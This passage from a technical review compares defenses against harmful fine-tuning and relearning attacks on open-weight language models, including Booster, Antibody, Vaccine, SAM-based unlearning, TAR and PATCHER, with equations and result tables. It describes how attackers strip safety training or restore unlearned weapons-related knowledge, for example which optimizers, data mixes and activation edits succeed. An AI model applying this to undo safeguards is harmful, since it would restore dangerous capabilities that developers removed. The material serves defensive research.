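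The first-order account, in which only the length of the harmful gradient matters, is incomplete. It implies that Booster's strength depends only on the product λα, but λ = 5 with α = 0.01 worked well, while λ = 1 with α = 0.1 failed, although its product is twice as large. The two settings' scores differ by 21 points, which is probably too much to be explained by variation between runs. Setting λ or α to zero turns Booster into SFT, and the three versions of SFT scored 27.0%, 31.8% and 33.7%, a range of 6.7 points. The two reported scores for Booster's default settings, 8.3% and 4.0%, differ by 4.3 points.

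Huang and colleagues also found that the best settings differ between tasks. This is a practical problem because the provider must choose one setting before knowing which tasks users will train on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* warns that poor settings can make the defense fail or destabilize training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which uses Booster as a baseline, tried 16 combinations and chose α = 0.02 and λ = 10.

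### Antibody's adaptive penalty

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, start from sharpness instead of a simulated attack. They define the sharpness of the harmful loss as

h(w) − ( min over ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ of h(v) )

SAM's sharpness measures how far a loss can rise nearby, while this sharpness measures how far it can fall. Both equal ρ‖g‖ to first order. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the minimum with one normalized gradient step, which gives Booster's penalty with ρ in place of α. The exact sharpness is never negative, but the one-step version can be, as in the overshooting example.

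The main difference in the alignment stage is that λ changes at every step. Let p be the gradient of the alignment loss and s the gradient of the sharpness. Ordinary alignment would move the weights along −p. Antibody looks for the direction d closest to p that still reduces the sharpness by a required amount a:

minimize over d ½‖p − d‖², subject to s·d ≥ a

If s·p is already at least a, then d = p. Otherwise the solution lies on the boundary, where s·d = a, and the shortest way to the boundary from p runs along s. So d = p + λs, and substituting this into s·d = a gives s·p + λ‖s‖² = a. Together the two cases give

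λ = max( 0, (a − s·p)/‖s‖² )

Nguyen and colleagues set a = 5‖s‖², so λ = max(0, 5 − s·p/‖s‖²). When the two gradients are perpendicular, λ equals 5, Booster's default. λ is below 5 when the alignment step already reduces sharpness and above 5 when it increases sharpness.

For example, let p = (1, 0). If s = (0.1, 0.2), then λ = 3, and if s = (−0.1, 0.2), then λ = 7. In both cases s·d is 0.25, so the sharpness falls at the same rate. With λ fixed at 5, s·d would be 0.35 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The guarantee holds only for small steps along d. In the experiments, AdamW rescaled the update for each weight, so the steps did not follow d exactly.

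Antibody's alignment made harmful gradients smaller. Nguyen and colleagues measured the gradients of individual examples just before the user's fine-tuning run. Harmful examples had larger gradients than harmless ones after SFT alignment, but smaller gradients than harmless ones after Antibody's alignment.

### Weighting the user's examples

Small harmful gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody also reduces the influence of harmful examples during the user's fine-tuning run. For each prompt x with answer y, the provider compares how likely the current model is to give that answer and how likely it is to give a generic refusal y_r:

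r = log( π(y|x) / π(y_r|x) )

A safety-aligned model should assign a higher likelihood to the refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. In a batch of 16, the weight of an example with score r is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over the batch. A harmless example with a score of 2 gets about 148 times the weight of a harmful one with a score of −3.

The weights help only if training on the remaining harmless examples leaves safety intact. A step on one example changes the loss on another by about −η times the dot product of their gradients. Nguyen and colleagues decompose this product by token and argue that it is small when the two examples are dissimilar, such as a math problem and a harmful request. Their argument is plausible for narrow tasks, but harmless data can also weaken safety, and these weights would not prevent that.

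Another risk is that the model being trained also produces the scores, so if it starts to comply with harmful prompts, it will give harmful examples more weight. To delay this, Antibody adds a refusal loss to the alignment stage, which trains the model to give generic refusals after the simulated harmful step has perturbed its weights. CTRAP, another defense that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, uses the same simulated step but trains the perturbed model to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed word such as "error", so that harmful fine-tuning would ruin the model.

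Antibody's second stage requires a provider that controls fine-tuning. Anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore the example weights and train normally.

### What each stage contributes

The BeaverTails subsets used for Booster had overlapping examples in the alignment, attack and evaluation data, so Nguyen and colleagues built separate sets. They tested Llama2-7B with 20% harmful data and 699 test prompts, and averaged three runs for every task except general instructions.

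| User's task | SFT, harmful score (%) | Vaccine (%) | Lisa (%) | Booster (%) | Antibody (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 36.3 | 44.2 | 22.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| News classification | 34.6 | 39.7 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| Math word problems | 23.9 | 23.6 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| General instructions | 39.5 | 55.9 | 11.4 | 36.9 | 24.2 |

Booster still helped when the data were separated. On sentiment classification, it lowered the harmful score by 61% relative to SFT, compared with 59% in the original experiments with the same share of harmful data. Vaccine did worse than SFT on three of the four tasks.

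Antibody had by far the lowest harmful scores on the three narrow tasks. On math, its score stayed at or below 1.3% as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from zero to 25%, while Booster's rose from 1.4% to 13.5%. On general instructions, however, Antibody gave harmful answers to almost a quarter of harmful prompts, and Lisa did much better. Harmless answers to open-ended questions may resemble harmful ones too closely for the weights to separate them.

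Adding Antibody's parts one at a time shows where the improvement comes from. These results are for math word problems:

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Fine-tune accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Sharpness penalty with adaptive λ | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| The same, with example weights | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| The same, with refusal loss (full Antibody) | 1.2 | 15.1 |

The sharpness penalty alone left a harmful score of 13.0%, higher than the 9.1% for ordinary Booster in the same setting. In theory, the two methods differ only in λ, which is adaptive in the sharpness penalty and constant in ordinary Booster. Yet in a separate comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found that an adaptive λ lowered Booster's harmful score, for example from 15.9% to 9.0% on news classification. The benefit of an adaptive λ is therefore uncertain. In the full method, it lowered the harmful score by less than one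 point on each of three tasks.

Antibody's advantage over Booster therefore comes mainly from the example weights and the refusal loss that supports them. Without the weights, the refusal loss is much less useful. Adding this loss to Booster lowered the harmful score from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 user examples but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. Nguyen and colleagues tested the weights only after sharpness training, so it is unclear how well they would work on an ordinary SFT-aligned model. The weights also lowered accuracy on the user's task by about two points, perhaps because they concentrate training on a few examples in each batch. Adding the refusal loss recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

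Booster followed by Lisa protects about as well as Antibody, which also suggests that the fine-tuning stage is important. Averaged over the three narrow tasks, Antibody's harmful score was lower than the combination's on Llama2-7B (1.3% vs. 1.8%) and Qwen2-7B (0.7% vs. 1.7%), but higher on Gemma2-9B (4.7% vs. 2.7%). Antibody's clearest advantage was its accuracy on Llama2-7B, which averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for the combination.

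Antibody also needs less alignment data than Booster. When Nguyen and colleagues cut both the safe and the harmful alignment examples from 4,972 to 1,000, Booster's average harmful score rose from 13.1% to 39.3%, while Antibody's rose only from 1.3% to 6.4%. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that 50 harmful examples are enough for Booster, because they kept the number of safe examples at 5,000.

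Antibody took 5.8 hours to align the model, compared with 5.1 for Booster and 1.0 for SFT. Unlike Booster, it also lengthens each user's fine-tuning, from 0.26 to 0.46 hours. Antibody kept the harmful score below 10% for up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The score rose sharply once the learning rate reached 0.0001, ten times the default, though a provider can avoid such rates. When Nguyen and colleagues tried harmful data from a different source, the weights still separated most of it from harmless examples, but they did not report a harmful score for that test.

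### Combining embedding and weight perturbation

Vaccine changes how training computes the alignment loss, and Booster adds a separate term, so one objective can include both:

minimize over w ( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of f(w, ε) ) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖) ]

Here f(w, ε) is the alignment loss with the embeddings shifted by ε. The shift doesn't affect the harmful term, so Vaccine's worst-case step stays the same, and each training step takes four gradients instead of Booster's three. Huang and colleagues tested this combination with only 500 alignment examples and 10% harmful user data:

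| User examples | Vaccine, harmful score (%) | Booster (%) | Vaccine and Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.7 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 60.2 | 26.6 | 23.8 |
| 1,500 | 72.2 | 47.5 | 44.4 |
| 2,000 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
| 2,500 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 68.7 |
| Average | 62.1 | 45.1 | 41.2 |

The combination did better than Booster at every size, by 3.9 points on average, and lowered fine-tune accuracy by 0.7 points. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. But the average gain is about as large as the difference between the two scores reported for Booster's default settings. The consistency across sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all five attacks probably started from the same two aligned models. The benefit is small at best, and neither method nor their combination withstood the longer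 attacks.

VaccineBooster, the version that Akram and colleagues tested in 2026, appeared to trade refusals for safer content. They attacked Llama2-7B with 500 harmful examples and no harmless ones, then judged the answers to ten harmful prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives higher scores to more harmful text:

| Method | Moderation score | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 0.411 | 3 of 10 |
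| Booster alone | 0.401 | 5 of 10 |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 2 of 10 |
| VaccineBooster, second run | 0.329 | 4 of 10 |

Akram and colleagues suggest that embedding perturbation makes answers less harmful, while weight perturbation preserves explicit refusals. Raising Vaccine's ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, though not steadily. The evidence about refusals is much weaker, because the number of refusals stayed at three or four as λ varied between 0.0001 and 0.1, and two runs with identical settings differed by two refusals.

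The experiment is also a poor test of Booster. It set λ to 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than Booster's default, and even λ = 0.1 had almost no effect in Booster's original experiments. The model labeled "Booster alone" may therefore have been close to an undefended one, but Akram and colleagues included no undefended model for comparison. VaccineBooster also shifted the embeddings further than Vaccine does. Vaccine divides its budget ρ among all the layers, whereas VaccineBooster shifted every layer by the full ρ, so with 32 layers the combined shift was more than five times as long.

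Akram and colleagues present the trade-off only as an observed pattern. The difference between five refusals and two is not statistically significant (p = 0.35). They estimate that confirming a difference of that size would take about 40 prompts per method, and that distinguishing refusal rates of 50% and 40% would take several hundred.

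## Sharpness-aware unlearning against relearning

Vaccine, Booster and Antibody train a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer can also train the model to lose the knowledge that a harmful answer requires. This is unlearning. It uses a forget set of texts containing the unwanted knowledge and a retain set of other texts, and minimizes

F(w) + λR(w)

The forget loss F is low when the model predicts the forget set badly. The retain loss R is the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

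Relearning is a short fine-tuning run that restores unlearned knowledge, often with only a few texts from the forget set. In both relearning and harmful fine-tuning, the developer trains the model once, and someone else then changes the weights to lower a loss that the developer wanted to keep high. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) therefore applied SAM to unlearning in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*.

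### Perturbing only the forget loss

Their objective is

minimize over w ( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of F(w + ε) ) + λR(w)

The perturbation applies to the forget loss F but not the retain loss R. Each training step computes three gradients. The first finds the worst-case perturbation for F, the second is the gradient of F at the perturbed weights, and the third is the gradient of R at the original weights. The update combines the last two. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) draws the same connection to SAM and uses it to choose which weights to change.

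Most of the experiments use negative preference optimization (NPO) as the forget loss. Let r be the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

F = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βr))

and the slope of F with respect to r is 2/(1 + exp(−βr)). For a single text, the worst-case step raises r as fast as possible, so it points in the same direction as a relearning step on that text.

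The slope starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 0.05 and r = −100, it is 0.013, and plain NPO has almost stopped suppressing the text. If the worst-case step raises r to −60, the slope there is 0.095, so SAM gives the text's gradient about seven times as much weight. SAM therefore continues to suppress texts that one step could bring back.

The shrinking slope also weakens the argument for the method. Fan and colleagues derive their objective by assuming that the attacker maximizes F, but real attackers usually minimize the ordinary training loss, whose slope with respect to r does not shrink. The forget loss can therefore level off while the attacker's loss is still steep. Walter and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers, where confident predictions made the loss flat without making the network robust.

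### Curvature and other smoothing methods

To first order, SAM, like Booster, adds a penalty whose gradient is proportional to Hu, but here H is the Hessian of F and u is the direction of F's gradient. At a stationary point, only the sum of all the gradient terms has to be zero, so this does not support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that training drives Hu toward zero and thereby reduces curvature. For the loss ½cx², for example, Hu has size c everywhere, so training cannot shrink it. SAM can favor regions of lower curvature only where curvature varies.

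They compared SAM with four other ways to smooth the forget loss:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing (RS) | Replaces F(w) with the average of F(w + ε) over Gaussian noise ε |
| Gradient penalty (GP) | Replaces F(w) with F(w) + ρ‖∇F(w)‖ |
| Curvature regularization (CR) | Replaces F(w) with F(w) + γ‖∇F(w + μu) − ∇F(w)‖ |
| Weight averaging (WA) | Keeps a running average of the weights, (n·w_avg + w)/(n + 1) |

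RS used three noise samples per step. CR penalizes the size of the gradient's change over a short distance μ. This size is about μ‖Hu‖. WA averaged the weights every five steps, starting at step 100 of 125.

### Scores before and after relearning

The main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the biology part of WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Random guessing scores about 25%. The attacker trained on 20, 40 or 60 random forget texts for one epoch, or on 20 texts for up to three epochs. Each score after relearning averages five random draws. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where lower is better, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before relearning.

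| Method | MMLU (%) | WMDP, no attack (%) | 20 texts (%) | 40 texts (%) | 60 texts (%) | 20 texts, 3 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO + SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 |
| NPO + RS | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| NPO + CR | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| NPO + GP | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| NPO + WA | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 |

Plain NPO returned almost to the original model's accuracy after training on 40 texts. SAM had the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in every attack. It resisted repeated texts better than new ones. The attacks in the last two columns both used 60 training examples, but 60 different texts raised SAM's accuracy to 55%, while three passes over 20 texts raised it only to 41%. SAM and the gradient penalty agree to first order, but their accuracies differ by 16 points in the last column, so the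 first-order account leaves out much of what SAM does.

SAM lowered MMLU accuracy by two points, but the choice of unlearning method affected it far more. RMU, which pushes the model's hidden activations on forget texts toward a random direction, kept MMLU accuracy at 57%. SAM helped RMU little against relearning: after an attack that fine-tuned the model for three epochs on 20 texts, WMDP accuracy was 64% with RMU alone and 59% with SAM added. Fan and colleagues attribute this small benefit to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7, while the attacker can change every layer. SAM helped more with GradDiff, which raises the ordinary loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. WMDP accuracy after the same attack was 64% with GradDiff alone and 47% with SAM added.

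On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting copyrighted text, the gains were smaller. A model trained on the Harry Potter books scored 99.6 for verbatim recall before unlearning and 0 afterward. Relearning brought the score back to 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM. On BBC news articles, it returned to 56.6 and 51.5, close to the original 58.3. (The paper gives two different ranges for the number of relearning texts, 75 to 125 in one place and 200 to 600 in another.)

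The best radius was 0.01. A radius of 0.001 didn't reduce verbatim recall after relearning. In Fan and colleagues' results for the Harry Potter books, the model also forgot completely at a radius of 0.1, although they write that this radius prevents forgetting. But its score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

### Adversarial prompts

Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models through their inputs, using an algorithm to search for nonsense text that would restore the correct answer when placed before a WMDP question. This text greatly raised the accuracy of the NPO model but not that of the models trained with SAM or RS, although neither had trained on altered prompts. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that SAM makes image classifiers somewhat more robust to adversarial inputs. NPO alone barely changed the first few words of the original model's answers,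 and adding smoothing changed them much more.

Two details make the result less convincing. The published examples show the same string in front of each question for every model, so the search may not have targeted the SAM model specifically. In one example, the SAM model answered a biology question by repeating the letter "n", with or without the string. A model that answers a whole subject with nonsense is hard to jailbreak on that subject, but it has also lost harmless knowledge.

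### What the loss landscapes can establish

To show that smoothing worked, Fan and colleagues plotted the prediction loss at w + x·r₁ + y·r₂, where w is the model's weights and r₁ and r₂ are random directions. On the forget set, the loss changed abruptly around the NPO model's weights and much more gradually around those of the smoothed models. On the retain set, the plots hardly differed. A leveled-off forget loss cannot explain the flatness, because the plots show the ordinary prediction loss, which an attacker lowers.

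The plots cover only two random directions, but an attacker follows the gradient, and the loss surface can be steep in that direction even if it looks flat in the other two. RS smooths random directions, yet its model relearned far more than SAM's over three epochs. The plots show that the methods changed the surface, but not that flatness caused the robustness.

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) instead recommend increasing sharpness on the forget set for image classifiers. They prove for a two-layer network that SAM normally avoids memorizing noise, but loses this property on the forget set when training raises the loss there. Their method, Sharp MinMax, splits the network in two, training one part on the retain set with SAM and the other to maximize sharpness on the forget set. It gave their best unlearning results. However, they aimed to erase individual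 training images rather than a field of knowledge, and overfitting to those images can help erase them.

### Erasing hallucinations in multimodal models

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to models that describe images. The unwanted behavior is mentioning objects that are not in the image. The paper's method, SARE, builds on EFUF, an earlier unlearning method that uses an image-text matching model to find phrases that fit the image poorly. SARE perturbs only the loss on those phrases, not the losses on accurate phrases and whole sentences. The threat is also milder, because it is ordinary fine-tuning for a new task, which could bring the errors back.

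The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Before unlearning, this share was 49.4% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl-7B.

| Test | LLaVA, EFUF (%) | LLaVA, SARE (%) | mPLUG-Owl, EFUF (%) | mPLUG-Owl, SARE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 41.8 | 34.4 | 43.6 | 37.3 |
| 60 relearning samples | 45.8 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 42.3 |
| 140 relearning samples | 48.9 | 34.6 | 59.1 | 45.8 |
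| LoRA on about 10,000 samples | 48.2 | 37.9 | 58.6 | 47.2 |
| Prompt asking for every object | 50.5 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 37.5 |

With SARE, the share started lower and rose less in every test. On mPLUG-Owl, 140 samples raised it by 8.5 points with SARE and 15.5 with EFUF. SARE added only 7% overhead per step because training changed just the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model.

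The result depended on the radius. On LLaVA, 0.05 and 0.10 worked about equally well on this measure, but at 0.15 the share was 50.2%, as if no unlearning had taken place. The default settings produced 29.1% in this comparison and 34.4% in the main results, so differences of a few points are unreliable. Fang and colleagues did not measure sharpness because it takes too much computation at this model size. They treated resistance to relearning as a sign of flatness, so their results cannot show that flatness caused the resistance.

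### Larger budgets and independent tests

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much more training. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn the whole forget set, retrained it on 80% of that set for 100 epochs, and tested it on the other 20%. The table shows the highest accuracy during retraining, smoothed over ten epochs. The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity.

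| Unlearning method | Biology (%) | Biology, with SAM (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Cybersecurity, with SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 66.7 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| RMU | 49.8 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 47.6 | 33.0 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 47.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 29.7 | 31.4 | 37.2 | 28.5 |

SAM gave essentially no protection when combined with NPO, the pairing that did best in the original experiments. It did better with some of the other methods. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, and CIR removes from each update the directions that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues fairly call SAM's gains inconsistent, but on cybersecurity, combining MLP Breaking, CIR and SAM led to less relearning than their own method did (28.5% compared with 31.6%). The biology test has only about 29 held-out questions,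 so small differences mean little. The 47.4% figure is also doubtful because its entire row of results reappears for another dataset.

Their explanation for CIR's success implies that unlearning lasts longer if it moves the weights in directions where the attacker's loss is flat. Along a direction in which that loss has curvature c, T steps with learning rate η leave a fraction of about exp(−ηcT) of the unlearning change, so undoing the change along a direction with a hundredth of the curvature takes a hundred times as many steps. SAM applied to the forget loss doesn't select for these low-curvature directions.

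*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from smoothing, even against a 20-example attack. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After relearning, the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten ones was 0.348 for plain NPO, 0.414 with SAM, 0.442 with RS and 0.579 with CR. But these three variants had forgotten much less than plain NPO before the attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about their resistance to relearning. NPO with weight averaging is a fairer test because it had forgotten as much as plain NPO, and it relearned just as much (0.349). Yin and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the vanishing slope of losses like NPO's, which smoothing does not correct.

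A determined attacker has little reason to stop at 60 texts. In the original experiments, accuracy reached 50% with SAM after 40 texts, compared with 43% for plain NPO after 20, so doubling the data more than canceled SAM's advantage. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports 36% for NPO with BECON against 60 texts, but that is still a small attack. At the SFT speed that Huang and colleagues measured for Llama2-7B, 60 steps take about 22 seconds.

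The attacker can also change the method. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), relearning with plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, but relearning with the AdamW optimizer did recover forgotten information. The strongest attack mixed forget and retain data. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the attacker chose poor settings. Some attacks need no fine-tuning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes one that removes certain directions from an unlearned model's hidden activations. This attack restored accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7%, about the same as before unlearning.

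## TAR and PATCHER: training against long simulated attacks

Vaccine, Booster and SAM each prepare a model for one small step, but an attacker who has the weights can train all of them for thousands of steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one early AdamW step on all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model moves them a distance of about 0.39, nearly four times the length of Booster's default simulated step.

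TAR and PATCHER instead simulate an attack of many steps and train the model to stay safe at the weights the attack reaches. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses by how their training represents the attacker. It groups TAR with Booster because both simulate an attack and then impose a requirement on the attacked model. It also points out that nothing enforces such protection once the developer has released the weights. The protection's value therefore depends on how far it extends beyond the simulated attack.

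### TAR: an attack inside every update

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed TAR (tampering attack resistance) mainly to protect unlearning. An initial safeguard first removes the unwanted knowledge by pushing the model's hidden activations on forget texts toward fixed random vectors. TAR then makes this harder to reverse. Each update of the weights θ goes as follows:

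1. Starting from θ, run 64 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning on forget texts, as an attacker would.
2. At every fourth step, compute the gradient of the defender's loss at the attacked weights, always on the same batch of held-out forget texts.
3. Return to θ and compute the gradient of a retain loss. This loss combines the usual prediction loss on other texts with a penalty for changing the model's hidden activations on them.
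4. Update θ with a weighted sum of these gradients.

For biosecurity, the simulated attacks used one of two biology datasets, or ordinary text followed by forget texts, each at two learning rates. Training took 750 updates.

The gradients in step 2 are only approximately right. Let h be the attacker's loss, f the defender's loss, and z_t the weights after t attack steps, with z₀ = θ. If the attack uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the exact gradient of f(z_T) with respect to θ is

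(I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηH_{T−1}) ∇f(z_T)

where H_t is the Hessian of h at z_t. The product describes how a small change to the starting weights alters the point where the attack ends. Computing it for a language model would take far too much computation, so TAR drops it and applies ∇f(z_T) directly to θ. In effect, TAR treats the attack as a fixed displacement that does not depend on where it starts.

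Dropping the product can cause a large error. In a direction where h has curvature c and ηc = 0.01, each attack step shrinks a change to the starting weights by 1%. After 64 steps, 53% of the change remains, and after 300 steps only 5%. Using the approximate gradient amounts to assuming that the whole change remains, so the defender can put effort into changes that the attack will undo.

The choice of f also matters. An earlier method by Henderson and colleagues, for smaller language models, tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss became very high for the first few attack steps but stayed low later in the attack. Maximizing the entropy of the model's predictions on forget texts worked better. This entropy is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token. With this loss, TAR eventually disrupted all 64 steps.

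### TAR's results and limits

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, with each attack running for 500 steps by default. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU subjects unrelated to the forgotten topic. Scores after attacks are averages over all attacks.

| Topic | WMDP, undefended (%) | WMDP, RMU after attacks (%) | WMDP, TAR before attacks (%) | WMDP, TAR after attacks (%) | MMLU, undefended (%) | MMLU, TAR (%) |
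|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, while TAR kept accuracy close to guessing on two of the three topics. But TAR lowered general-knowledge accuracy by 7 to 13 points before any attack. For the biosecurity model, reducing the weight on the defender's loss from 4 to 1 reversed most of this drop, raising MMLU accuracy to 62.5%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy after attacks to 39.9%.

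TAR's protection lasted well beyond the 64 attack steps simulated in training. In five runs of a 1,000-step attack, each with the data in a different order, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps and then varied between runs. Training against simulated attacks of 8, 16 or 32 steps protected the model for less time. TAR also worked less reliably against LoRA attacks and some learning rates not used in training.

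Training against a particular kind of attack helped most against that kind. Adding the simulated attacks that start with ordinary text lowered WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 29.7% after similar real attacks, but only from 44.9% to 35.2% on average across all attacks.

When TAR kept the knowledge hidden, the attack also left the model with low general accuracy. This may not matter to the defender, but a user whose harmless dataset happens to contain forget-set material could end up with a damaged model. Fine-tuning on unrelated economics texts worked normally, raising accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% while WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

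TAR did much less for refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues replaced entropy with the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. After five attacks that trained on harmful conversations, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the original model. Before the attacks, TAR's rate was higher than the original model's, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 8.1 to 6.3.

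The computation required limits how long the simulated attacks can be. Each update needs a new 64-step attack and takes about 80 gradients, 64 for the attack and 16 for the defender's loss. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. Simulating an attack of several hundred steps this way would take proportionally more computation.

### A network that generates the attack

Instead of simulating fine-tuning, Sanyal, Ray and Mandal's *AntiDote* trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to write harmful LoRA additions for the model. The hypernetwork reads the activations that a harmful prompt produces in one layer and outputs the two small matrices of an addition to that layer. Training alternates between the hypernetwork, which is trained to make the altered model prefer the harmful answer, and the model, which is trained to prefer the safe answer despite the addition.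 A separate loss, computed without the addition, preserves general abilities.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with up to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. The harmful score averaged 38.6% with SFT, 9.6% with Booster and 7.4% with AntiDote, so AntiDote improved only a little on Booster.

The hypernetwork generates attacks quickly, but they differ from fine-tuning in two ways. It tailors each weight change to a prompt, as Vaccine does with its embedding shifts, whereas an attacker must use the same weight change for all prompts. The hypernetwork's changes are also low-rank, so they are a limited substitute for an attack on all the weights.

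### PATCHER: one attack for a thousand updates

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, simulates real fine-tuning but makes each attack last much longer and reuses its result. It repeats the following loop 15 times:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps.
2. Subtract θ from the copy's weights to get the attack vector δ, the total displacement caused by the attack.
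3. Return to θ and train for 1,000 steps on harmful prompts with safe answers, keeping δ fixed. The loss is αf(θ + δ) + (1 − α)f(θ), where f is the alignment loss and α = 0.5.

The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe as released. Although no term directly raises the harmful loss, that loss was higher during simulated attacks than with SFT.

PATCHER needs much less computation per update than TAR because it reuses each simulated attack. One loop takes 300 gradients for the attack and 2,000 for the defense, or 2.3 per update, compared with about 80 for TAR. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 15,000 updates took 2.25 hours with PATCHER, 1.00 with SFT and 3.32 with Booster. TAR took 2.50 hours for only 250 updates, so 15,000 would have taken about 150 hours. PATCHER used 44 GB of memory, compared with 35 GB for SFT and 71 GB for TAR.

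A parallel version runs attack and defense at the same time on separate GPUs, so the defense uses attacks on slightly older weights. This cuts the time to 1.55 hours but needs 91 GB of memory in total. It protected about as well in most tests, though on one benchmark attack success rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

Keeping δ fixed for 1,000 steps allows a shortcut. Suppose that along the direction of δ the alignment loss is ½c(x − a)², with its minimum at a. PATCHER's loss is then lowest at θ = a − αδ, and

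f(θ + δ) − f(θ) = ½cδ²(1 − 2α)

With α = 0.5, the best position for θ is half an attack vector before the minimum, so the attack moves the model across the minimum to a point with the same loss. That loss is a quarter of what the same attack would produce if θ had started at the minimum. The loss surface is no flatter, since c is unchanged, and a longer attack in the same direction would go past the protected point.

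The measurements fit this simple model surprisingly well. In the last loop, the gap between the two losses shrank toward zero as α rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and became strongly negative at higher values of α. Some of PATCHER's protection may therefore come from moving the weights back along the attack direction.

Fresh attacks limit the shortcut because each starts from the new weights and uses different examples. Over successive loops, the alignment loss rose more slowly during the simulated attack, eventually more slowly than with SFT. Protection against earlier attack vectors therefore carried over to new ones, at least when the harmful data came from the same source.

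### The two propositions

PATCHER supports its design with two propositions about the first-order gradient. Ideally, the defender follows the gradient of f(z_T(θ)) with respect to θ, where z_T(θ) is the result of T attack steps from θ. The relative error σ is the distance between the gradient used in training and this true gradient, divided by the length of the true gradient.

In Proposition 1, the simulated attack has T_train steps and the real one T_test, and the defender uses ∇f at the end of the simulated attack. Then

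σ ≤ η[ M_h T_test + M_f G (T_test − T_train) ] + terms of order η²

under these assumptions:

- Both attacks use plain gradient descent on the same harmful data with the same learning rate η, and T_train is at most T_test.
- The harmful loss h is twice continuously differentiable. In a convex region containing the attack paths, the gradients of h and f change by at most M_h and M_f times the distance moved.
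- Between steps T_train and T_test, the gradient of h is at most G times as long as the gradient of f.
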